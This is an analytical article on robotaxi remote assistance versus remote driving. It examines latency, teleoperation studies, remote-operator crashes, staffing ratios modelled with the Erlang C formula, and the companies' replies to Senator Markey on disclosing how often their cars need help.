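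These experiments all support keeping remote driving slow, but they are weak evidence about remote assistance. A remote driver constantly corrects the car's position using a picture of where it was a moment ago. Each correction comes late, which can create the need for another one. An agent who answers a question about traffic cones doesn't make these continuous corrections. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. To find one, researchers would have to vary the response time and count how many answers were no longer correct when they arrived.

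### Advice that arrives too late

Advice is stale if it was right for the scene the agent saw but is wrong for the scene the vehicle faces when it acts. *LAVQA* (2025), a proposal for helping remote operators allow for delay, gives a formal definition of the problem. An operator sees the scene at time $t$ and chooses an action $a$, such as a lane change. The vehicle carries it out after a delay $\tau$, at time $t + \tau$. If $S(a, \tau)$ is the probability that the vehicle hits nothing at that moment, the action counts as safe when

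$$S(a, \tau) > 1 - \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the risk that someone has decided to accept. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the action needs a better than 99% chance of avoiding a collision. The hard part is that the operator has to guess how everything in the scene will move during the delay, with no instrument for calculating the odds.

For remote assistance, the delay that matters is how old the agent's picture of the scene is when the answer arrives, which includes the agent's thinking time. A cyclist riding at 15 mph towards a stopped robotaxi covers about 1 m during 150 ms of latency, but about 34 m during a five-second response. Making the link 100 ms faster would barely reduce the total delay.

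Motional's and Waymo's cars check the advice again when they execute it, which helps much more. The agent's choice may be five seconds old, but the ADS compares it with current sensor data, so the only delay left in the check is the vehicle's own processing time. Zoox's general counsel made the same argument in the company's letter, writing that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the agent's video or audio was stale.

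That claim is believable for cyclists, parked cars and other things that sensors detect well, but less so when the advice is about what something means. Suppose a car can't interpret a police officer's gesture and an agent confirms that the officer is waving it through. If the officer then raises a hand to stop traffic, the car has to recognise the new gesture, even though it needed help with the first one.

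An expiry time on commands offers some protection here, because the car doesn't have to detect what has changed. May Mobility told Markey that its system prevents vehicles from executing expired commands. The company listed this as a cybersecurity measure and didn't say how soon a command expires, but the same rule should also block advice that is simply old. A short limit would make stale advice rarer but lead to more repeated requests.

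Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information in the Austin school bus case. This seems unlikely, because the bus's signals were already on when the car stopped for it, and the agent worked at one of Waymo's American centres, where latency is lower. A simpler explanation is that the agent saw a current picture and misread it.

### Does it matter how far away the agent is?

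Markey's office argues that greater distance between vehicles and agents raises the risk of lags and lost connections, making it harder to give timely and safe guidance. The criticism is aimed at Waymo, the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Waymo replied that physical distance matters much less than "network distance", meaning the route that data takes and the equipment it passes through. As evidence, it said that its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency to its cars. Markey's office responded that, by Waymo's own figures, latency is two-thirds higher from abroad than from the United States.

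Both are partly right, because the effect of distance depends on how far the signal travels. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so an extra 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, which would hardly show in Waymo's rounded figures. But San Francisco is about 11,000 km from Manila, and a signal between them would take around 55 ms even through a perfectly straight cable. Distance could therefore explain more than half of the 100 ms gap between Waymo's American and foreign centres, and no improvement to the network would remove that part.

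The longer link to the Philippines adds about 200 ms to a round trip. Agents there only give the cars advice. If they were driving, the delay would be a good reason to object, because a car at 30 mph would travel another 2.7 m before responding. If advice takes five seconds from Arizona, the longer link alone would make it 5.2 seconds. Differences in how long requests wait, or in how quickly agents understand an American street, could easily be larger than that. Markey had asked for the delays at each centre, which would have shown whether overseas agents are slower to help, but Waymo gave a single average response time for all centres.

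## Why do remote staff advise rather than drive?

Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than advice is. The companies' letters give several other reasons. Some are about engineering, but others are about cost or legal responsibility and would apply even if the connection were perfect.

### Delay, sight and a lost connection

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), a study of wireless networks in Modena, Italy, treats low and predictable delay as a condition for practical remote driving. But delay is mainly a reason not to drive remotely at high speed. *Introducing ROADS* cites work by Cummings and colleagues, who considered it unsafe to make a remote operator take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. Remote driving could still be used for vehicles that are moving at less than 10 mph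 or have already pulled over. These would include a car stuck in an alley, but most companies rule out remote driving there too, so delay alone doesn't explain their policy.

A remote driver also has less information than the vehicle's automated system. The vehicle's sensors measure distances all around it, while the driver gets compressed video on a screen and can't feel the vehicle move. *Introducing ROADS* describes the HAVOC project, in which 15 participants oversaw ten automated trucks and had to drive one themselves in two of five incidents. They complained mainly that they lacked the information to control the truck properly. They wanted a 360-degree view and were unsure when the truck could take over again.

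Better displays may narrow this gap. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) tested whether a bird's-eye view that merges sensor data helps remote drivers. Eighteen people each drove a full-size car remotely around an obstacle course three times, with a different display each time. The researchers recorded lap times, collisions, and stopping and parking accuracy.

An ADS with good sensors can still misinterpret a scene. It may treat smoke as a solid obstacle, for example, when a person with a poorer view would recognise it as smoke. This favours letting the person interpret the scene while the ADS moves the vehicle, which is roughly how remote advice works.

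If the connection fails during an advice session, the ADS is still driving and can stop or pull over, but a remotely driven vehicle loses its driver. Engineers can reduce this risk with on-board protections. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a remotely driven vehicle can stop safely when the link drops, lower its speed limit near other objects, and block steering commands that would cause a collision.

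But those protections may fail or get in the way when a remote driver is most needed. If a car has stopped because it mistakes smoke for a wall, a collision blocker that uses the same perception will stop the remote driver too. Switching the blocker off would let the car move, but the remote driver would then have to spot every real obstacle on a delayed video feed.

### Security, cost and responsibility

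Aurora's trucks don't accept remote steering, braking or acceleration commands, so, as Interiano points out, neither Aurora's staff nor an outsider can drive one remotely. May Mobility likewise gives its agents no access to the systems that control speed, braking and steering. Omitting remote driving is an engineering advantage because it leaves attackers no remote driving function to hijack.

An intruder in the advice channel could still do harm by giving false answers. In Austin, a single honest mistake sent a car past a school bus. Tesla, which does allow remote driving, relies on hardware-based login, encrypted links and a speed limit. The speed limit would also restrict the damage an intruder could do, as long as the intruder couldn't change it.

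Advising also costs less than driving, because a remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time, while an adviser can move between several. Participants in *Introducing ROADS* dealt with up to four requests at once, which would be impossible if they were driving. A robotaxi company saves on labour only if it needs far fewer people than cars, so it can't afford to have people drive routinely. But a remote driver who steps in for one minute a week would cost very little, so cost is a weak reason to rule out remote driving as a last resort.

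Keeping the ADS in charge also avoids dividing responsibility for driving. Motional told Markey that its ADS cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator. Ruling out handovers has some engineering value, because confusion during a handover can leave neither the person nor the software monitoring the road. The legal value is probably greater, because if a remote agent can drive, investigators of any crash must first establish who was driving.

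The arrangement also suits the companies. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, writes that if remote assistants are really drivers, this raises important questions about their qualifications, licences, jurisdiction and accountability, and accuses the industry of putting these questions off. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, so Waymo in particular would have many such questions to resolve if regulators decided that its agents were driving.

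### Cars that advice cannot move

If the software can't find a path it accepts, the car stays where it is, even if the remote advice is sensible. A company that rules out remote driving must then send someone to the car.

Emergency workers sometimes move driverless cars themselves. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that it knew of two cases in which first responders disengaged and moved its cars during the worst of the San Francisco power cut. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026) describes an emergency call that TechCrunch obtained through a records request. The highway patrol had turned traffic around, but a Waymo agent told the dispatcher that "our car is not able to turn around" and wanted officers at the scene to drive it away.

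A Waymo car also blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin in early 2026. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that the car was sideways in the road, attempting a U-turn, with the ambulance behind it. About 30 seconds into a bystander's video, a police officer arrived, scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo, and disengaged the ADS. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the ambulance took another route and that police said there were no serious consequences.

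This incident is the strongest argument for remote driving, because someone had to drive the car and a police officer at a shooting had to do it. A remote driver might have finished the U-turn in a few seconds. But a chaotic emergency scene is a bad place to drive with delayed video and a limited view, and the officer could see what was around the car.

Some newer vehicles make this kind of help harder. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A police officer can't just get in and drive one away. This design makes remote driving more useful but not essential, since Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel either and Zoox still rules out remote driving.

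### Tesla's direct control

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, operators take direct control only as a last resort. They can first give advice, change the car's path, reboot its systems, or "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. If none of that works, they can request direct control, which the ADS has to grant. They can take over at up to 2 mph and then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover it.

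Tesla also wrote that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary, which is stricter than the 2 mph limit elsewhere in the same letter. Before accepting commands, the car checks the connection and its own systems. Tesla may also withhold some functions depending on the car's situation.

Crash reports to NHTSA include crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) adds two from August.

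| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The first two cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The other three crashes caused only property damage. In Dallas, the car had stopped between a concrete mixer and the SUV, so it had very little room to begin with.

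Lambert correctly notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that went well would not have led to a crash report. Tesla doesn't publish the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they fail.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, so remote operators were driving in about 12% of them. Tesla describes direct control as rare and limits it to very low speeds, so remote driving must account for far less than 12% of the distance its robotaxis cover. This suggests that remote driving has a much higher crash rate per mile than the ADS. The comparison is harsh on remote operators, because most of their crashes were at walking pace or slower and they take over in awkward places where the ADS cannot continue,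 though remote driving is meant for those places.

The reports are also unclear about who was responsible for the driving. Tesla reported all five crashes with its ADS "verified engaged", although the written accounts describe a remote operator driving, and in two reports it didn't list a remote operator in the driver field. A company avoids this kind of confusion if its remote staff can't drive at all.

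The three crashes since Tesla's March 2026 letter were all at 2 mph or less. Tesla may have tightened its limits after the two faster crashes, or the later ones may have happened in tighter spaces.

### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo has built a function that comes close to remote driving, for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, where waiting is especially dangerous. Waymo wrote in its letter of February 2026 that a specially trained member of its US-based Event Response Team could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At that time, Waymo had used the function only in training.

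Waymo's tool is for getting off a fast road, while the Tesla in the Houston crash was on a dead-end residential one. The two situations therefore seem rather different, although Electrek describes the tool as almost exactly what was needed in Houston. Waymo's tool is also much more limited. An agent can only choose a fixed angle and can't weave between obstacles, so there are fewer ways to steer into something. However, the car would move at less than a metre per second, so 15 metres would take about 17 seconds with traffic passing.

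Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used its remote-driving tool outside training, and Electrek was still relying on that statement in July. Motorhead found no remote driver in any of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. This is good evidence that no remote driver has crashed a Waymo, but crash reports wouldn't show whether the tool had been used successfully.

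By building a way to move its cars remotely, Waymo has accepted part of the case for remote driving. The company evidently thinks that advice might fail to move a car from one of the worst places to be stuck, and that waiting for a crew could be more dangerous than a crude remote manoeuvre.

### Remote driving as a service

Some companies use remote driving for the whole trip. Shi and colleagues call this continuous remote driving and distinguish it from helping a robotaxi, because the vehicle has no active ADS and nobody inside to drive. Vay, a company founded in Berlin, launched such a service in Las Vegas in January 2024. A remote driver brings an empty rental car to the customer, who gets in and drives it normally. After the rental, a remote driver takes the car away.

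Delivering cars to customers by remote driving makes commercial sense even though each remote driver can handle only one car at a time. The customer does most of the driving, which leaves the remote driver free to deliver another car, and the company doesn't have to develop an ADS. Most of the arguments for advising rather than driving don't apply, because there is no ADS to advise. Delay and lost connections matter even more, since the car has no automated driver to fall back on. Germany regulates remote driving under a different ordinance from autonomous vehicles.

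There is much less evidence about Chinese robotaxi companies. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote operators who can drive the vehicles. Waymo also contrasted itself with Chinese companies in its letter to Markey, but it had a competitive reason to do so. Neither source establishes how often Chinese operators drive or at what speeds. They may drive routinely, or only as a last resort, as Tesla's do.

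### What experiments have compared

Researchers divide remote operation into several "teleoperation concepts". In direct control, the operator drives the vehicle remotely. In trajectory guidance, the operator plans the vehicle's movement and the vehicle follows the plan. In waypoint guidance, the operator marks points on a map or camera image, software joins them into a path, and the vehicle determines how to drive along it.

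According to *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022), waypoint guidance copes better with network delay because the vehicle makes the final decision. But the remote operator can do little to adjust the drive once it has begun, so the vehicle may keep stopping and starting.

Very few studies have compared such methods with direct control. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found only one comparison of direct control with trajectory guidance, a simulation in which trajectory guidance coped better with delay and slippery roads but took longer. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) found no published comparison between direct control and entering the path and speed separately, and aimed to provide one. In an earlier study, 19 participants sent waypoints to a real vehicle under delay and with limited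 images, but the study tested no other control method.

*Trajectory Guidance* (2024) tested the method on a full prototype taxi. The operator needed extra time to plan before the car could move, but in some situations the whole manoeuvre may still have been quicker than under direct control. This doesn't necessarily contradict the simulation, because a remote driver who has to inch past an obstacle may lose more time than the planning takes. The study didn't measure the operator's workload.

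*Introducing ROADS* has the most detailed numbers, though it didn't include direct control. Each of its 23 participants tried all three methods with one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, and had 120 seconds per round to resolve them all.

| Measure | Choosing a path | Waypoints | Drawing a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum inputs per request, without zooming | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
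| Usability (out of 100) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Deviation from lane centre, adjusted for progress | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Drawing a trajectory also led to the most missed requests, especially when four cars needed help at once. The cars strayed over a third further from the centre of the lane when participants set waypoints or drew trajectories than when they chose a path. These results suggest that people do better when the vehicle handles more of the detail. But the participants were aged 18 to 28 with no experience of remote operation, and the simulator had no network delay, which would probably have worsened the results for the more hands-on methods.

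*Introducing ROADS* cites an earlier evaluation in which eight industry experts tried six concepts. The researchers recommended a combination that lets remote staff correct the car's perception, choose among its plans, or share control of the driving. That seems sensible, since a car may need help with any of these. Together, the experiments support advice as the normal method, but they can't show that a company should do without remote driving.

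### Where advice becomes driving

Shi and colleagues, who come from German research institutes, universities and industry, propose distinguishing assistance from driving by how the vehicle uses a person's input. An ADS senses its surroundings, plans a movement and then carries it out by controlling the steering, brakes and motor. The person is assisting if the vehicle uses their input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the part that carries out the movement.

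The equipment on the operator's desk therefore doesn't determine whether they are advising or driving, and a mouse could be a driving control. Shi and colleagues describe an operator who uses a steering wheel and pedals to show whether to drive over a strange object or around it. If the software treats this as information about the object, the operator is giving advice.

Researchers have not always put the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving there. *Introducing ROADS* counts trajectory guidance as assistance, but notes that the 2022 survey classed it as remote driving.

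A drawn path, a nudge and a steering wheel differ in how much they leave to the vehicle.

| | Drawn path | Nudge command | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the motion? | The ADS | The person orders a short, slow movement and the vehicle carries it out | The remote driver |
| Who can refuse? | The ADS, before or during the manoeuvre | Tesla's cars can refuse if the connection or their systems are faulty | Tesla's ADS can refuse to hand over control |
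| Who must notice danger? | Mainly the ADS | Unclear from the companies' descriptions | Mainly the remote driver |

The nudge is the hardest to classify. If Tesla's planner receives the command and plans a safe way to carry it out, the nudge counts as assistance under Shi and colleagues' definition. If the command goes directly to the motor and steering, it is driving. The same applies to Waymo's 2 mph tool, and neither company has explained which way its system works. A nudge may fit better under "remote intervention", a separate category that Shi and colleagues mention and other researchers use for overriding the ADS without sustained driving, for instance by starting or stopping the vehicle.

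Koopman objects to defining driving only as operating the controls, arguing that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving task, because watching the road is as much a part of driving as steering. Waymo has described an agent's advice as only "one additional input", but Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades. SAE International's definition offers some support for Koopman's view, since it counts performing even "part" of the driving task in real time as remote driving.

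Koopman suggests that a Waymo car might really drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. A Waymo agent doesn't fit that description well, because they have no brake pedal and aren't expected to prevent a collision. Koopman is more convincing on the narrower point that an agent can cause a dangerous movement without controlling it, as the school bus case showed.

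Shi and colleagues' analysis leads to a similar concern. If an agent tells the ADS that an area is clear, the ADS may ignore an object it had detected there and be less able to avoid a collision. They therefore consider continuous monitoring necessary when advice takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain, even though the ADS is still driving. Waymo returns agents to the pool once a car proceeds, which is reasonable if the car is still within its domain, but an agent who has told the car to disregard an obstacle should keep watching until the car is safely past it.

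## How many vehicles can one remote agent support?

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and that these workers stepped in to help a car every 2.5 to 5 miles. *Robotaxi Economics* (2023), a blog post that quotes the article at length, concluded from these figures that Cruise's remote staff would cost more than the taxi drivers they were replacing.

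Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system* includes a fuller reply, in which Vogt said the newspaper's mileage figure measured how often cars opened a session, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked at anything. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, company spokesperson Tiffany Testo put the interval at 4 to 5 miles and said Cruise typically had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

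The figures of one and a half workers per car and one worker per 15 to 20 cars differ because they count different people. The New York Times counted the whole operations staff, and a robotaxi fleet needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars as well as remote assistants. Testo counted only remote assistants, and apparently only those on duty at a given moment. Testo's figure is the staffing ratio, the number of vehicles for each remote agent on duty.

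An operator also needs far more staff on the payroll than on duty at any one time, because a week has 168 hours. According to Interiano, Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next. This averages 42 hours a week, so Aurora needs four people to keep one seat filled around the clock, before accounting for holidays and sick leave. At Tesla, a shift typically includes 7.5 hours of active work, so if staff worked five shifts a week, each seat would need about four and a half people.

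On that basis, 100 Cruise cars needed five to seven agents on duty and perhaps 20 to 30 on the payroll. The New York Times' ratio implies 150 operations workers for the same cars, so remote assistants may have been less than a fifth of the staff the article described.

Cruise's figures are also reasonably consistent with each other. An agent with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy 30% of the time, and one with 20 cars at 4% is busy 80% of the time. If the cars averaged 12 mph, which is a guess, they covered 4 to 5 miles in 20 to 25 minutes. A session that took up 2 to 4% of that time would have lasted between 24 seconds and a minute.

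Cruise had stopped carrying passengers by the time Vogt replied. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi's software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's driverless permit that month, and regulators accused Cruise of withholding details. Fortune (2024) reported that an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team had seen. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's figures therefore describe a service that no longer operates, but few companies have published anything as specific since.

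### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, according to its letter to Markey. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. If its agents worked the same hours as Aurora's or Tesla's, Waymo would need to employ around 300 of them to keep 70 on duty, or about one for every ten vehicles.

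Waymo also disclosed that its cars drive more than 4 million miles and make 400,000 paid trips a week. With 70 agents on duty at all times, that week includes 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours, or about 340 miles and 34 paid trips per agent-hour.

These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting. Suppose each agent handles one session at a time and all 3,000 vehicles are in service. At most 70 of them can then be in a session with a person at once, so the share of vehicle time in live sessions cannot exceed

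$$\frac{70}{3{,}000} \approx 2.3\%$$

That limit is too low if many of the vehicles are charging, being cleaned or parked. The mileage gives a better idea of how many are driving. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles every hour. At an average of 15 mph, that takes nearly 1,600 moving cars, or 23 for each agent. At 25 mph, it takes about 950, or 14 for each agent. The limit on driving time spent in sessions rises to 4.4% at 15 mph and 7.4% at 25 mph.

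The same calculation can be done per trip, without guessing the speed. Waymo has about 106 seconds of agent time available for each paid trip, including the time agents spend between sessions. Agents can therefore help for at most that long per trip on average, which is too little for them to be secretly driving each car remotely.

Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent doesn't show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did. If sessions take 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives, which is more often than Cruise's cars opened them. The ratio also isn't clearly better than Cruise's 15 to 20. If Testo meant cars out on the road, the comparable Waymo figure is about 14 to 23. However, Waymo's headcount covers other jobs too, so fewer than 70 agents are advising cars on how to proceed, which counts in Waymo's favour.

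Waymo has grown since February. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 Waymo robotaxis in September 2026. With 70 agents, that would be 54 vehicles per agent, but Waymo has had seven months to hire more and told Markey it would adjust staffing as the rate of requests changed. The number of trips is also uncertain. Herger extrapolates from the San Francisco Bay Area to about 4 million rides a month, whereas 虎嗅网's *马年里小马智行的隐忧* (2026), an article mainly about the Chinese company Pony.ai, gives just over 500,000 paid Waymo trips a week, or about 2.2 million a month. The February figures are still the better basis for a calculation because they all come from the same company at the same time.

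### Calculating how many agents a fleet needs

A fleet operator must decide how many agents to put on duty without knowing exactly when vehicles will need help. Telephone companies faced this problem a century ago, and the formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone companies is still used in call centres.

The calculation starts with the offered load, the average number of agents who would be busy if nobody ever had to wait. For a fleet of $N$ vehicles that each need an agent for a share $p$ of the time, it is

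$$A = N \times p$$

If 100 vehicles each need help 3% of the time, the average load is three vehicles at once. Three agents could keep up with that load only if they were never idle, but demand varies, and five vehicles may need help at one moment and none at another. The agents could never make up the time lost in quiet moments, so the queue would keep growing.

With $c$ agents, where $c$ is larger than $A$, the Erlang C formula gives the probability that a car has to wait because every agent is busy:

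$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{A^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{A^k}{k!} + \dfrac{A^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-A}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers the cases where at least one agent is free. The other term, which is also the numerator, covers the cases where all agents are busy. For a load of 3 and five agents, that term is 5.06 and the sum is 16.38, so the chance of waiting is 5.06 ÷ 21.44, or 24%.

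If sessions last $s$ seconds on average, the mean wait across all requests is

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}} \times s}{c - A}$$

For 30-second sessions, the average wait is about 3.5 seconds across all cars. Most cars don't wait at all, and the 24% that do wait 15 seconds on average. The chance of waiting depends only on the load, so it stays the same if sessions are twice as long but half as frequent, although the waits double.

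The wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly as the cars need more help. For 100 vehicles and five agents, with 30-second sessions:

| Share of time needing help | Offered load | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 6% | 0.6 s |
| 3% | 3 | 24% | 3.5 s |
| 4% | 4 | 55% | 17 s |
| 4.5% | 4.5 | 76% | 46 s |
| 5% | 5 | – | No stable level |

At 5%, requests bring in work as fast as five agents can clear it, so backlogs from successive busy spells add up and the queue never settles at a stable length. The mean wait of half a second at 2% can mislead a fleet manager about spare capacity, because the service would break down if the cars needed only two and a half times as much help.

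### Why large fleets need fewer agents per car

A fleet ten times as large, with 1,000 vehicles and 50 agents, still has 20 vehicles per agent. If each vehicle needs help 3% of the time, the load is 30, and the chance that a vehicle has to wait for an agent is about 0.06%, compared with 24% in the smaller fleet. The mean wait is less than a millisecond.

Random variation matters less in a large group. The number of cars that need help at once typically varies by about the square root of the load. For a load of 3, that is 1.7, more than half the average. For a load of 30, it is 5.5, less than a fifth of the average, so 20 spare agents are far more than are needed to cover random variation.

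The larger company could use this to cut its staff to 36 agents. Its vehicles would then be about as likely to wait for an agent as the small fleet's, and their mean wait would be shorter.

| Vehicles | Agents | Vehicles per agent | Chance of waiting at 3% | Mean wait | Share at which the queue becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 24% | 3.5 s | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 0.06% | Under 0.001 s | 5% |
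| 1,000 | 36 | 28 | 21% | 1.1 s | 3.6% |

A company can therefore raise its staffing ratio by 40% just by growing, without its cars driving any better. This is another reason to be careful about treating the gap between Cruise's ratio and Waymo's as evidence of progress, since Waymo's fleet in February was more than seven times the size of Cruise's 400 cars.

The last column shows how often the cars can need help before the agents are overloaded. With 50 agents the limit is 5% of the time, but with 36 it is only 3.6%, which the fleet would reach if the need for help rose by one fifth. On an ordinary day, the two arrangements seem almost equally good to a rider, who would hardly notice one second.

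Pooling also explains how Cruise's ratio could have worked at the upper end of Vogt's range. If one agent were assigned to the same 20 cars, each needing help 4% of the time, 80% of requests would have to wait, and the mean wait would be two minutes. If 20 agents shared 400 such cars, only about a quarter of requests would have to wait, and the mean wait would be two seconds. An agent in a large pool can therefore support many more vehicles than an agent working alone, so no single number applies to all fleets.

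### Where the model fits badly

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently. This is reasonable when one car meets a double-parked van and another meets a bag in the road, but not when a power cut stops hundreds of cars together. Pooling does not help with such surges, which the next section covers, because the whole fleet needs more help at once.

The formula also assumes that any agent can take any request, whereas Waymo certifies its agents task by task. Each restriction splits the pool of agents, and in the extreme case, dividing 50 agents into ten groups of five, each with its own 100 cars, raises the chance of waiting back to 24%. Waymo's arrangement is much less rigid, but waits are likely to be shortest for simple tasks that every agent can do and longest for difficult ones, where a stuck car is most likely to be in someone's way.

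Cars, however, withdraw some requests because they have solved the problem themselves. These withdrawals shorten the queue, most of all when it is long, so a fleet with many of them can manage with fewer agents than the formula suggests.

The model's results also depend on what counts as a session. Sessions get longer if an agent who tells a car to disregard an obstacle should keep watching until the car is past it. Adding 30 seconds of watching to every 30-second session would double the load of the 100-car fleet from 3 to 6, more than five agents could handle. The fleet would then need nine agents to bring the chance of waiting back to about 20%. Most sessions wouldn't need the extra watching, but a company might be reluctant to promise it because of the extra staff. Letting each agent handle several cars at once is a poor solution, because participants in *Introducing ROADS* missed more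 requests when four cars needed help at the same time.

Waymo's average response within "a matter of seconds" could come from agents who are nearly idle or from agents who are almost always busy. In the model, seventy interchangeable agents could be busy 90% of the time and still keep the mean wait for 30-second sessions to a little over a second.

### The missing number

The whole calculation depends on $p$, the share of time for which cars need a person, and none of the seven companies gave Markey that figure. The senator had asked them for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and none of them provided that either.

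The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that this refusal hides the vehicles' "true level of autonomy" from the public. If agents help frequently, the cars still rely heavily on people even when nobody drives them remotely. The office was especially critical of Tesla, partly because its operators can drive the cars remotely and because the company has used the name "Full Self-Driving" to sell a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision.

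"Level" is an unfortunate word here, because a car that requests advice every mile can still be Level 4 if it stays safe without an answer. But Markey's underlying concern is still valid. One Level 4 fleet might need help 0.1% of the time and another 4%, and a city deciding whether to welcome hundreds of robotaxis would have good reason to want to know which it was getting.

The companies mostly answered that the figures are confidential. Waymo wrote that disclosing them would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress and plans for growth. Tesla and May Mobility also cited trade secrets, and Nuro added security and privacy concerns. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its approach, although it offered Markey's staff a private briefing.

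The trade-secret argument probably has some merit. A competitor who knew Waymo's request rate by city and time of day could estimate its labour costs and see where its software struggles. A single national average would reveal much less, and it seems unlikely to help anyone build a better car. Waymo also listed its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although the same letter gave the numbers of agents and vehicles, from which a ratio can be calculated.

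The other argument was that the numbers would be misleading. May Mobility wrote that its rate of sessions changes continually as the technology improves, so past results are of little use for predicting future ones. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most of them before an agent answers.

Cruise's experience partly supports this argument. Its cars opened a session every few miles, which Gizmodo presented as evidence that they were "not actually driving themselves, all the time". That figure counted sessions that ended before anyone looked the same as sessions in which an agent guided a car through a building site. It did cause confusion, but this came from publishing it on its own. Once Cruise added the share of time spent in sessions and the number of cars per agent, readers could estimate how much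 human labour each car used, as in the calculations above.

Markey also requested the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the driving plan. This measure would exclude the withdrawn requests that Waymo was worried about, but it would still need a common definition. If a person approves a plan that the car would otherwise have abandoned, the approval changes what happens even though the plan stays the same.

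Measuring this shouldn't be difficult. Waymo told Markey that it already tracks how often requests come in by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and Zoox had to report its agents' guidance to federal regulators every month. Confidential reports of that kind would let a regulator compare companies and would address most of the trade-secret objection, but they wouldn't satisfy Markey's demand for public disclosure.

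### What the staff cost

*Robotaxi Economics* examined whether Cruise could ever have made money. It estimated that owning a $150,000 robotaxi cost about $90 a day. A human Uber driver earned about $18 an hour after expenses, or $144 for an eight-hour day, so the robotaxi alone cost $54 less. Paying 1.5 workers per car at the same rate added $216 a day, so the robotaxi then cost $162 more than the driver.

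The post's figure is a sound rough estimate of what all those workers cost, but the post wrongly treats them as remote drivers. With one agent on duty around the clock for every 15 to 20 cars, each car uses 1.2 to 1.6 hours of agent time per day, which costs $22 to $29 at $18 an hour. Nearly nine tenths of the labour cost in the post's estimate must therefore have gone to workers other than remote agents.

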